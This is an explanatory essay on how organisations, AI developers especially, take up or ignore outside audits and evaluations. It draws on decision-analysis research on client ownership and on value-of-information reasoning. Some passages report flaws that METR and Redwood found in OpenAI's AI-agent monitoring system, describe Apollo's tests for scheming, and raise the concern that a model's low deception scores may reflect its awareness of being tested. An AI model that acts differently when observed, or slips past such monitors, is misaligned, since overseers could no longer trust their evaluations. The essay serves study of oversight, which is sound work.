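# Why organisations adopt or ignore evaluations and audits built by outsiders

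## Outside assessments and what it means to adopt one

An outside assessment is a model, test, evaluation or audit of an organisation or its product, built by people who do not work for it. Organisations respond to such work in very different ways. In the summer of 2026, two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the nonprofits it had since patched every flaw affecting its live safeguards. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The program's maker, Northpointe, disputed the analysis and kept selling the program.

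Most outsiders who assess AI companies are in a position closer to ProPublica's than to METR's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments use only public information and products anyone can use. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, then have wide discretion over which results they adopt. Regulators have similar discretion. They can require an outside assessment, rely on an existing one, or ignore it.

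### What outsiders build, and who asked for it

The term "outside assessment" is used for four kinds of thing. A risk model describes the ways an activity could lead to harm and gives each a probability, or at least a ranking. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare products. A capability test checks whether a particular system can do a particular thing, such as give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. A compliance audit checks an organisation's records and practices against a standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) makes comparison with predefined standards central to its definition of an audit. It also counts ProPublica's work on COMPAS as an audit, although ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which standard of fairness applied.

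Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms or refutes a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures or describes something. The distinction applies to all four objects. They find that outside work on AI is mostly evaluation, partly because developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. This matters for adoption because a company can always reply that a bad score means something else, but it has to correct or defend a claim that has been shown to be false.

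An assessment is uninvited when its subject did not ask for it, invited when the subject agreed to it or commissioned it, and mandated when the law requires it. ProPublica's assessment was uninvited, as are public scorecards that grade developers on their published safety policies, such as the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings. METR's and Redwood's assessments were invited because OpenAI agreed to them.

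The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, sorts invited assessments into three types by what the developer wants from them. In "confirmation", outsiders check whether the developer's own tests were sound by rerunning them or reviewing the reasoning. In "robustness", they test the same safety claims with methods they choose themselves. In "supplementation", they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Developers are probably more likely to adopt the results of some types than others. A developer that hires biologists because it has none has more or less decided to use their answer, while a robustness test can contradict the developer's own result, and then somebody has to decide which method to trust.

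Mandated assessments have often followed disasters. Brundage and colleagues recall that American law required drugs to be approved before sale only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The European Union's AI Act gives some checks on high-risk AI systems to notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states designate. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between invited and mandated assessment. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories commit to independent external evaluation where they can find qualified assessors. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the Act.

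### Payment, choice and publication

The party that asks for an assessment is not always the one that pays for it, picks the assessor or decides what the public reads. The law required Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, to have its accounts audited, but Enron chose and paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen, so the mandate did not make Andersen independent. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting.

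Assessments invited by a single company can also differ in who pays for them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to examine its safety practices, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, while it has discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. An assessor that funds itself still depends partly on the developer, because developers choose whom to let in and an assessor who wants to see the next model needs the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues think this can subtly pressure assessors to soften their reports, whoever pays.

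Control over publication varies just as much. OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from that summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it removed. In an earlier engagement, METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the American government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

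Uninvited assessors keep full control over publication, but often have no other way to influence the organisation. Those who are invited typically give up some of that control in exchange for a closer look. This may be a reasonable trade, since a company that hears of a security hole in private has time to close it before attackers read about it. But it leaves the assessor with fewer ways to respond if the company does nothing.

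### Five steps of adoption

Adoption is a matter of degree, and "used" or "not used" hides most of what is interesting. Five steps cover the range:

1. Ignored: the subject gives no public sign of having read the assessment.
2. Acknowledged: the subject replies, if only to dispute the findings, as Northpointe did.
3. Cited in public: the subject brings the findings into a document of its own. For an AI developer this is usually the system card, which it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.
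4. Changes a practice: the subject alters a safeguard, a test or a procedure because of the findings, as OpenAI says it did.
5. Decides an action: the result settles whether the subject releases, delays, restricts or withdraws something, so that a different result would have led to a different action.

The steps are ordered by how much the assessment influences what the subject does. A subject can skip steps; a developer that quietly repairs a fault has reached the fourth without passing through the third. A higher step is not always better, because benchmarks contain errors and testers sometimes fail to draw out what a model can do. An organisation that lets a faulty test decide a release is worse off than one that discards it.

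The fifth step is demanding because the subject has to let an outsider's result override its own schedule. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations from inside a company "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions. The law can impose the fifth step without the subject's consent. Where the AI Act requires a notified body's approval before sale, a product that is refused approval cannot be sold on the European market.

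### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Organisations differ in how they use a finding as well as in how far they act on it. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the American sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "use". Later writers in programme evaluation, the field that judges whether schools, clinics and welfare schemes work, mostly reduced them to three. Use is instrumental when a finding directly informs a decision or a change. It is conceptual when the finding changes how people understand their problem without settling anything in particular. Weiss thought this kind was probably the most common in government. Use is symbolic when people cite a finding to justify what they had already decided, or to appear well supervised.

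Instrumental use is the easiest kind to recognise. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in unreleased AI models, and that the developers dealt with the problems before release.

Apollo Research's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, illustrate conceptual use. The model showed low rates of deception. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recounts Apollo's concern that these low rates might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. An engineer who takes this concern seriously will be more suspicious of later low scores, including those from in-house tests, even if no safeguard or release date has changed.

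Symbolic use is harder to establish because it depends on an organisation's motive. Some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods, which offers readers reassurance but nothing they can check. Developers can have honest reasons for leaving out these details, such as keeping information about biological tests from people who would misuse it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such reasons explain all of the omissions.

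These three kinds of use do not correspond exactly to the five steps. Changing a practice is usually instrumental, though an organisation can also make a change for show, such as setting up a committee. A citation in a system card may be symbolic, or it may record a real change. Conceptual use can leave no public trace, so an assessment that looks ignored may have had more influence than one the organisation cited.

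### How much the assessor may see

Access limits what an outsider can find. Charnock and colleagues divide access into what the assessor may do with the model, what information the developer shares and how much time the assessor has. They define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below it.

| Access level | Work with the model | Information from the developer | Time |
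|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Send prompts and read the outputs, including the model's written reasoning; try versions without safety training; switch safety filters on and off | Outline of the training topics, standing instructions to the model, list of safeguards, statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey box" | Train the model further on the assessor's own data; see the probabilities behind its choice of words; see how safety filters respond | Detailed account of the developer's testing methods, settings for tools and outputs | At least 20 business days |
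| AL3, "white box" | Read and alter the model's internal states; train it towards an objective the assessor defines; inspect the safety filters directly | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Some prominent evaluations fell short of even AL1. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week to evaluate them. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose inner workings the developer keeps private. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert adopted the three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (May 2026) and interpreted the top one broadly to include the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

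Deeper access makes results more accurate. A tester who can only send prompts may miss an ability that a little further training would bring out, and then report that the danger is absent. Deeper access also has drawbacks for the developer, including a real risk of exposing secrets. An assessor can work out parts of a model's architecture from word probabilities alone.

The levels describe tests for dangerous capabilities, but some outside work needs access to things outside the model. METR and Redwood's researchers had access to internal code and documentation and to some of OpenAI's technical staff. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. An uninvited assessor usually has only the public product, which is less access than AL1. This complicates comparisons between invited and uninvited assessments, because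 if organisations act less often on the uninvited ones, the reason may be either the lack of an invitation or the thinner evidence.

### The main assessors

Four organisations recur in the AI cases. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much substantial work AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research specialises in tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with more than 100 technical staff, and it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, as Hurel and colleagues note. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small division of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers.

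CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget by the Associated Press's count. Private assessors are also small. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, and guessed that a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI.

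### What a reply can show

An organisation's published reply to an assessment does not show that the assessment caused any change. OpenAI announced patches for flaws that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring system, but CNA reports that the two assessors had not verified the fixes. They examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so some of the flaws might have disappeared anyway. Crediting the assessors with the repair would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without them, which its announcement cannot show.

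Both parties also have reasons to say the assessment worked, because a success makes the company look responsive and the assessor look useful. Selection bias adds to the problem, since companies that invite assessors may already be inclined to fix things and can direct assessors to problems they already meant to fix.

An assessment's influence can also be underestimated. A company may act on a finding but keep quiet about it because it fears a lawsuit or doesn't want to show attackers where the vulnerability was. An assessment can also have an effect before it takes place. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier, in which case the reviewers find little and appear to have changed little. Stronger evidence of influence requires a comparison, such as with a similar organisation that nobody assessed, a dated record of what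 the assessed organisation planned before the assessors arrived, or a written commitment to respond to a given result in a given way.

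## Decision analysts on who owns a model

Operations research, the use of mathematical models to help run organisations, grew out of military work in the Second World War and spread to companies in the 1950s. By the 1960s some practitioners were complaining that managers ignored most of what they built. Many of them came to attribute this to a lack of client ownership. Clients own a model when they feel that it expresses their own view of the problem and is theirs to use and change. This differs from legal ownership, since a company can pay for a model and keep the files without feeling that the model is its own.

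Almost all of the evidence comes from commissioned models, which limits what it can show about uninvited assessments. The failures are still informative, because these clients had asked for help and did not use it.

### Why managers left models unused

Churchman and Schainblatt (1965), in *The Researcher and The Manager*, defined the "problem of implementation" as working out what the scientist and the manager should each do so that the manager uses the scientist's results. They sorted opinion into four positions, according to who has to understand whom. In one, neither has to understand the other, since the scientist delivers and the manager decides. In another, the manager has to learn the science. In a third, the scientist has to learn enough about the manager to persuade him. Churchman and Schainblatt favoured the fourth, "mutual understanding", in which each learns how the other thinks.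 Bennis (1965), in *Commentary*, summed up their position as the only true path to using research, and possibly the least comfortable one. An analyst who tries to understand a manager may discover that the manager had good reasons for rejecting the model.

John Little, who built marketing models for large companies in the 1960s, opened *Models and Managers* (1970) by writing that the big problem with management science models is that "managers practically never use them". In *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (2004), he recalled the article as a protest at a time when operations research was turning mathematical and a shrinking share of its published papers reported models in actual use.

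Little saw four obstacles to managers using models. Good models were hard to find, because many left out the variables that managers could control. Good data for them were even harder to find. Managers did not understand the models, and went back to simple mental ones that often considered one variable at a time. Most models also omitted critical issues for which nobody had credible measurements. Only the third obstacle concerns the manager's understanding. The others are defects in the models or their data, and a manager who ignored such a model may well have been right.

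His remedy was the "decision calculus", a set of numerical procedures that processes data and judgements to help a manager decide. He gave six requirements for one that a manager would use:

1. Simple: the manager can easily understand it.
2. Robust: it is hard to get absurd answers from it.
3. Easy to control: the manager knows which inputs would produce a given output.
4. Adaptive: users can adjust it as new information arrives.
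5. Complete on important issues: it includes every important effect, even if somebody has to estimate the size of the effect by judgement.
6. Easy to communicate with: the manager can change the inputs quickly and understand the outputs.

Completeness was the radical criterion, because most academics at the time expected a modeller to work from a single consistent set of data. Little thought an important effect belonged in the model even if the only number for it was the manager's own guess. Including such guesses made the model more relevant and also more the manager's own. Making a model easy to control has a danger, though, because a manager who knows which inputs produce which answer can choose the inputs that give the answer he wants.

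### How a group builds a requisite model

Little's requirements describe a finished model, but Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, was more interested in how people arrive at one. In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), he defined a requisite model as one whose form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem, even if a better model could be built.

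The "problem owners", meaning everyone responsible for some part of the decision, build the model with a specialist. The specialist provides a structure, such as a decision tree or a list of criteria, and the problem owners fill in the options, the probabilities and how much they value each outcome.

Then they look at what the model recommends, and somebody usually feels uneasy. Phillips treats this unease as a sign that either the model lacks something the person knows or the person's intuition is wrong. The group tries to find out which. It changes the model, or somebody changes their mind, and they look again. The specialist can help with a sensitivity analysis, altering one input at a time, or several together, to see whether the recommended option changes. If it doesn't, the group can stop arguing about those inputs.

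The group stops when no new intuitions arise, and at that point the model is requisite. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025) added another sign that the work is done: the decision maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. Both signs are psychological, and neither requires anyone to check the model against events.

### The product-safety case

Phillips's first published case concerned a medium-sized British manufacturer whose best-selling product brought in 70% of its revenue. The product had nearly killed a user, and the managing director feared that the government would ban it, so he wanted a safer design. Over 11 months the board of directors heard repeated presentations and rejected any change. The board had some reason to hesitate, because new microchip technology threatened to take sales from even a safer conventional product.

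The managing director hired Phillips, who interviewed the sales, finance and production managers separately and then drew a decision tree himself. Such a tree starts with a choice, branches at each uncertain event and ends with the consequences of each path. The analyst gives every branch a probability, then calculates an option's expected value by multiplying the value at the end of each path by the probability of getting there and adding the results. The uncertainties here were when the rival technology would appear, when the company's own new technology would be ready and how well the product would sell.

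When the managing director saw a draft of the tree, he remembered that an earlier launch had gone badly, so Phillips added that possibility to the new product's side. The final tree had 20 paths for the new product and 30 for the old one, not counting further branches for the profit calculations. The managing director then got his team to agree on the probabilities.

At the next board meeting the decision tree favoured the new design. Several directors disputed the probabilities and financial figures, and a portable computer recalculated the result for each objection. *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), Phillips's original account, describes the directors making the assumptions more and more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead. That took three changes together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new product at that meeting.

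To see why this settled the matter, suppose the new design leads by 10 points and each of three pessimistic assumptions takes 4 points off that lead. A director who believes one assumption still sees a lead of 6, and a director who believes two sees a lead of 2. Only a director who believes all three has a reason to vote for the old product. Directors who disagreed about the assumptions could therefore still agree about the vote.

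If Phillips's account is right, the model changed the board's decision, because the same board had refused the same change for 11 months. But the case doesn't fit the theory of ownership neatly, because the directors had not helped to build the tree. Phillips says he was behaving like a traditional management consultant of the time. The directors attacked the tree and saw what happened to their objections. So the chance to test and alter a model may matter as much as helping to build it, an idea that laboratory researchers have since examined with forecasts people can adjust. That would help outsiders, who can offer a board this chance more easily than they can get it to build a model with them.

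But this outsider had a powerful sponsor. The managing director commissioned the work, his own managers supplied the numbers, and he explained the decision tree to the board. The account comes from the analyst. Nobody can say whether the board would have given in at the twelfth month without the managing director.

### Decision conferences and the transitional object

Around the same time, Cameron Peterson, the technical director of an American consulting firm called Decisions and Designs, found a faster method by accident. He expected the head of Westinghouse's elevator division to bring a small team to a workshop, but about 20 managers arrived. Peterson worked with all of them for three days, and they left with a printed report whose results they had agreed on. This became the decision conference. *Decision conferencing* (2006) describes the usual form, in which a group of key people meets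 for two days and builds a model during the meeting. An impartial facilitator guides the stages of the discussion but contributes nothing to its content.

One of Phillips's clients was Robb Wilmot, who ran International Computers Ltd, then Britain's largest computer company. He had £200 million to spend on developing alternatives to mainframe computers. A few days after his decision conference, Wilmot came to the London School of Economics to try out different judgements in the model. Some results looked better to him and some worse, and he then told Phillips to close the computer because he knew what to do.

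By 2025 Phillips had generalised from such episodes to describe the model as a "transitional object", a psychoanalytic term for something like the blanket that helps a small child cope with being apart from its mother. In Phillips's account, a requisite model helps contain the decision maker's anxiety about the future. The group can use it to try out possible futures without committing to any. Afterwards the client may keep the model to monitor progress, or throw it away.

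Phillips never learned what Wilmot decided to do with his £200 million, and he says it doesn't matter. That may be reasonable for a consultant who had relieved his client's unease, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether outside models change what organisations do. On this account, a client may discard a model because he has finished with it, and an observer would have trouble telling him apart from a client who ignored it.

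The account also starts with a worried client, but in an uninvited assessment the outsider is usually the one who is worried. A transitional object helps a client cope with unease, so it has no role when the client feels none. Northpointe, for example, gave no public sign of unease about COMPAS when ProPublica published its analysis.

### Expert-built and facilitated models

Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Facilitated modelling in operational research*, give the standard names for two ways of working. In the expert mode, the client hands over a problem, and the consultant builds a model, finds the best or nearly best solution and recommends it. In facilitated modelling, the consultant and client do all of this together, starting with defining the problem. Barons (2025), in *Risk, uncertainty, decision and stakeholders*, explains why the expert mode often disappoints. Analysts rarely know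 a field well enough to offer sound options alone, and people with an important problem react quickly against a model that does not match their understanding of it. She still allows the expert mode for some stages of a process shared with the client. For related reasons, nuclear regulators want plant operators to own their risk models.

Phillips describes a case that comes close to comparing the two methods. In the 1980s a large British organisation that was considering a new factory had already paid a decision analysis consultancy, whose staff interviewed key people, built a model on their own and returned to present the best course of action. The organisation told Phillips that the consultants had not dealt with the underlying problem. He then ran a decision conference, in which the group came to prefer refurbishing an existing factory, and the organisation soon did so. But this is one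 case, and the conference benefited from the consultancy's earlier work because, as Phillips says, the participants still remembered the information it had gathered.

*Techniques and Tools Providing Strategic Decision Support* (Humphreys and Wisudha, 1990), a report for the US Army, surveyed 58 tools for structuring decisions and gave four reasons why decision makers barely used many of them. Some tools were too abstract for senior people to understand. Some took no account of the decision makers' own preferences and judgements. Some gave the people concerned no way to interact with each other or with the tool. Others required people to take part in inconvenient ways, for instance by stopping until somebody supplied information in an awkward format. Despite the enthusiasm for involving clients, they can find involvement a nuisance.

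Rex Brown, an American decision analyst, put more of the blame on the analysts. In a 2005 article, "The Operation Was a Success but the Patient Died", he argued that analysts' priorities affect how useful their decision aids are. An analysis can meet the analyst's professional standards without helping the decision maker.

Client ownership matters more for some models than for others. Marshall Fisher, who built models for logistics and scheduling, told Little that companies use models in two ways. Some run automatically, such as one that plans delivery routes overnight, and these can be black boxes after a period of validation. Others support a manager who makes the decision, and for these Fisher had found that simple, transparent models beat complex ones every time. Most of his failures came from giving such managers a sophisticated black box.

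Little describes a stranger exception. Firms such as ACNielsen collect supermarket sales figures and use models to calculate, for example, how much a promotion raised sales. Managers buy the results and call them "data", often unaware that a model produced them. They don't need to feel they own the model, because they think its results are measurements. Organisations might accept an outside benchmark in the same way if their whole industry came to treat its scores as plain facts. They would then scrutinise it less than a model their managers had argued over.

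### What the clients of six projects said

Practitioners of group model building, in which a consultant and a client's staff build a simulation together, had long relied on their own success stories. For *Clients' opinions on group model-building*, Akkermans and Vennix (1997) interviewed about 80% of the participants in six commercial projects, on subjects from newspaper distribution to bank branches. They sorted some 70 hours of recordings by theme, rated each project on each theme and checked whether the ratings correlated as the textbooks predicted.

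The textbooks contained 11 common causal claims. Three held in all six projects, and three held in four or five. Akkermans and Vennix counted the other five as refuted.

| Result | Textbook claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Ownership leads to commitment; good communication leads to consensus; a skilled facilitator keeps the group focused |
| Partly confirmed | A thorough analysis gives confidence; simulation gives insight; involvement gives insight |
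| Refuted | Involvement leads to ownership; involvement makes the model more complete; support from top management leads to involvement; larger groups work more slowly; familiarity with the method improves communication |

Of the claims that failed, the most surprising was that involvement leads to ownership, which is close to the field's founding idea. Half of the projects contradicted it. In two, attendance was fairly low but ownership was fairly high. In another, a politically sensitive project at a service company, the chief executive forced everyone to attend, but people communicated badly and nobody felt that the model was theirs.

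Part of the trouble was that Akkermans and Vennix had defined involvement as being on the project team or in the room, which is a poor test of whether people took part. They concluded that open, effective communication creates ownership. This fitted all six projects but deserves some caution, because they found it by searching 55 further relations in the same projects. Fourteen of those fitted well, and with so few projects some will fit by luck. A participant who enjoyed a project may also praise both the communication and the model. Even the link from ownership to commitment depends heavily on the failure at the service company, because without it the ratings would hardly have varied.

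Akkermans was also the consultant on all six projects. He and Vennix took precautions, such as having a second person check the ratings and asking participants to review the conclusions. *Clients' Opinions on Group Model-Building*, a shorter conference version, adds that independent interviewers asked the questions. It also describes participation more favourably, as a cause of ownership provided that people are willing to cooperate and talk openly.

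The study most lacked a comparison, which more careful interviewing could not have supplied. No similar organisation worked with an expert-built model, or with no model, so the ratings cannot show that building a model together produces more commitment than a good consultant's report would. The evidence about learning is also self-reported. As Akkermans and Vennix point out, people may believe they learned when they did not, or may be ashamed to admit that they wasted their time. They also had no hard evidence that any company performed better afterwards, although participants in the first two projects said that theirs had.

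Research on decision conferences has similar limits. Humphreys and Wisudha's report summarises four studies that drew on 47 conferences from an unrepresentative set of organisations, and it treats their findings as working hypotheses only. *Decision development in facilitated modelling workshops* (2011) observes that published research rarely examined how events unfold inside a workshop. Some researchers have since begun recording what participants do in workshops. A comment on i2Insights' *Improving facilitated modelling* (2023) recommends this because the participants can see the effects for themselves. Recordings don't depend on memory or politeness, but they cannot show what the organisation did a year later.

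### Inherited models at Shell

The closest parallel in this literature to an uninvited assessment is a model that a manager inherits. Hocking and Orford, members of Shell's internal consultancy, wrote about this in *Changing Model Ownership When Needs Must* (1993). They built system dynamics models, which simulate how feedback changes a business over time, and they thought most of the benefit came from what the client learned while building one. But staff at Shell changed jobs every two or three years, so a model often outlasted the relationship in which it was built. The new manager inherited his predecessor's problem and a model that he had never asked for and might not know existed.

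Hocking and Orford set out four possible pairings.

| Client | Consultant | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Carry on; there is nothing to hand over |
| New | Original | Win the new client's acceptance of the model |
| Original | New | Pass the technical knowledge from one consultant to the other |
| New | New | Start again |

The pairing that resembles an outside assessor's position is a new client with the original consultant. The new client can spend time learning the model, ask for a different one or scrap the exercise. Hocking and Orford advise the consultant not to assume that the client is obliged to use the model. A newcomer who faces different problems from his predecessor's will not need it, and one eager to make his mark may not want it. If he thinks little of his predecessor, he will distrust a model built on his predecessor's views.

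The consultant should meet the new client early, before the client has settled on his own approach, but should not call unannounced. The consultant should present the project as a way to deal with a business problem and be able to explain every assumption and the source of every number, which is easier with records of the original sessions. A client who is new to this kind of modelling may first need an introduction to its ideas, or he will see only a black box.

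Hocking and Orford had the most success when they were willing to put the new client's assumptions and data into the model instead of protecting the integrity of their own work. In Phillips's boardroom, too, people who had not built the model accepted it once they could change it.

Hocking and Orford recommend a clean start when both client and consultant are new. By then, so much time has usually passed that the business may have changed and the model may no longer fit it. Neither person feels much ownership of the model either, which speeds its decline. A new consultant who points out flaws in an inherited model also shows his competence but may destroy the client's confidence in all of the earlier work.

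Their advice comes from experience inside one company. They do not count how many handovers succeeded, or compare those that followed the advice with those that did not. The conditions were also about as favourable as they could be for an unrequested model, because consultant and client worked for the same company and the client's predecessor had wanted the model. An outsider who sends an AI developer a risk model or a set of benchmark scores usually has neither advantage.

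The remedy does not transfer easily to outside assessments either. A consultant can let the client replace any assumption, because the model exists to help the client think. But if an assessor let a company rewrite the questions or the scoring, the result would no longer be independent or comparable with other companies' results.

### Acceptance and blind spots

Client ownership explains why people accept a model, but it doesn't show that the model is right. In *What Is an Adequate Model?*, Weil mentions a "consumerist" school of modellers who consider a model good if a user will accept it. A model could meet that standard while repeating its client's mistakes.

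Phillips's stopping rule is open to this objection because a group whose members all overlook the same danger will run out of new intuitions early and declare its model requisite. Sensitivity analysis does not help, because it varies only the assumptions already in the model. In the product-safety case, the tree included the possibility of a troubled launch only because the managing director happened to remember an earlier one.

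Some evidence supports this worry. According to Humphreys and Wisudha, groups under threat built models with few options and considered fewer criteria than groups that faced opportunities. If that holds more widely, clients build their narrowest models when they are in danger, which is when a safety assessment matters most.

Experiments on models that rely on managers' own estimates have had mixed results. Little reports two field experiments and one laboratory study in which such models improved decisions. In two other sets of laboratory experiments, by Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin, people who used a model based on their own judgement made worse decisions on average. Such a model can repeat a person's errors and make them seem more credible because they come from a calculation.

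Practitioners knew about this problem and had several replies. Phillips wrote in 1984 that a requisite model is more likely to be adequate if the problem owners hold varied views, the group makes good use of adversarial argument and the specialist provides a neutral perspective. Disagreement within the group is supposed to serve in place of an outside critic. In one decision conference, a company's marketers praised a new product and its accountants thought it too expensive to develop. The facilitator challenged them to keep the product's advantages and cut its cost, and they arrived at an option neither side had proposed beforehand, which was to share the development costs and profits with another organisation.

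Another reply is that outsiders also miss things that their clients notice. Phillips once helped a healthcare company compare agents that sharpen MRI images. He asked the experts to judge the benefits and risks for a typical patient, as he had done with drug regulators. They objected that radiologists treat individuals, and that a model of an average patient would be useless to many of them. Phillips would have built that model if he had worked alone, but the group ended up with eight types of patient, each with its own set of weights.

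Weil demands more than acceptance. He asks whether a model is worth its cost, whether managers trust it enough to base decisions on it, whether it is specific enough to act on and whether its conclusions are correct. He wants clients closely involved and the model to agree with all the available data about their organisation. The modeller can then check the client's opinion against the historical record. This helps less with a danger that has not yet occurred, since there may be no record to check.

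Phillips's safeguards depend on who attends, and the client usually decides that. A company can invite its marketers and accountants and still leave out everyone who thinks the product should not exist. The facilitator cannot easily make up for their absence. Phillips tells facilitators never to tell the client what to do, and to be wary of adding content of their own, because the client may come to depend on them. They may ask questions and, once the client seems ready, offer an idea phrased as "I wonder if". An outside assessor who has found a serious fault has to report it whether or not the client is ready.

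## Calculating what an outside assessment is worth to its subject

If a company would release its product whatever an assessment found, it gains nothing by learning the result first, even if it trusts the assessment completely. Decision analysts use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning a result before deciding. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised the calculation in the 1960s. It can explain why companies ignore some assessments without reference to client ownership.

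For a test, the formula is:

*Value of the test = expected loss from the best choice without the test − expected loss when the decision maker makes the best choice after each result*

An expected loss is a probability-weighted average, like the expected values in Phillips's decision tree. If the same choice is best after every result, the expected loss is the same with or without the test, so the test is worth zero. Its value cannot be negative if the result costs nothing to learn and the decision maker can ignore it.

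### A test that the developer would ignore

In this invented example, a developer can release a model now, or delay it at a cost of $50 million and remove any serious flaw. The chance of such a flaw is 10%. If the developer releases a flawed model, it loses $200 million, and society, including the developer, loses $1 billion. An outsider offers a test that catches 80% of flawed models but wrongly flags 30% of sound ones.

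Without the test, releasing costs the developer 0.1 × 200 = 20 on average. That is less than 50, so the developer releases.

To see what the test adds, suppose 100 of 1,000 such models have a flaw. The test flags 80 of the flawed models and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Only 80 of the 350 flagged models, or about 23%, are flawed.

| | Test flags the model | Test passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 35% | 65% |
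| Chance of a flaw, given the result | 22.9% | 3.1% |
| Developer's expected loss from releasing | 45.7 | 6.2 |
| Society's expected loss from releasing | 228.6 | 30.8 |
| Cost of delaying | 50 | 50 |

Even after a flag, releasing costs the developer less than delaying. It releases whatever the result, so the test is worth 0 to it.

For society, releasing without a test costs 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and delaying costs 50, so delay is better. With the test, society does best by delaying flagged models and releasing the rest. Delays then cost 0.35 × 50 = 17.5 and missed flaws cost 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, for a total of 37.5. The test is therefore worth 50 − 37.5 = 12.5 to society.

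Society gets that 12.5 only if someone who counts society's losses controls the release, as a regulator might. If the developer decides, the test changes nothing and society still loses 100 on average. A rule that made the developer follow the test would save society 62.5, but an order to delay every model would save 50 of that without any test.

### Changing one input at a time

When the developer would otherwise release, a quicker way to calculate the test's value is to take the loss it prevents by catching flaws and subtract the cost of all the delays it causes. Here the test would prevent a loss of 0.08 × 200 = 16 and cause delays costing 17.5. The developer would lose 1.5 by following the test and so ignores it, though small changes to the inputs reverse that decision.

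| Change, with everything else as before | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| False alarms fall from 30% to 20% | 3 |
| The test catches every flaw instead of 80% | 1.5 |
| Delay costs 40 instead of 50 | 2 |
| The developer's loss from a flaw rises from 200 to 250 | 2.5 |
| The chance of a flaw rises from 0.1 to 0.15 | 5.25 |

In this example, a test that misses a fifth of the flaws is worth twice as much to the developer as one that misses none, because it raises fewer false alarms. Most flags fall on sound models, and acting on each of these false alarms costs the developer 50. The developer starts to use the test once false alarms fall below about 27%.

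Liability, a developer's legal duty to compensate people it harms, could increase its loss. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that laws assigning clear responsibility for harm would motivate developers to invest in independent evaluations. The calculation partly supports this, but the test's value to the developer peaks at 22.5, when the loss is 500. Above 500, the developer would delay even without a test, so the test helps only by clearing some models for release. Above 1,625, the developer would delay even a model that had passed, so the test is again worth nothing.

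Real liability is also much harder to predict than a single number suggests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most American injury claims are dismissed or settled, so courts seldom establish the facts or set a precedent. It adds that by the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had left makers of vaccines and aircraft struggling to get or afford insurance. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) notes that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

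### When a result becomes evidence

The formula assumes that a decision maker can always ignore information without consequence. A company may not be able to, because a court can later ask what it knew.

American courts often judge carelessness by the Hand formula, under which a company is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the example, a delay costs 50 and the expected harm to society is 100 even before any test, so release may already be careless. But an injured person would struggle to prove the probability. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's internal risk assessments can replace the usual speculation about these figures with evidence that the other side can obtain. An outsider's report could provide the same kind of evidence.

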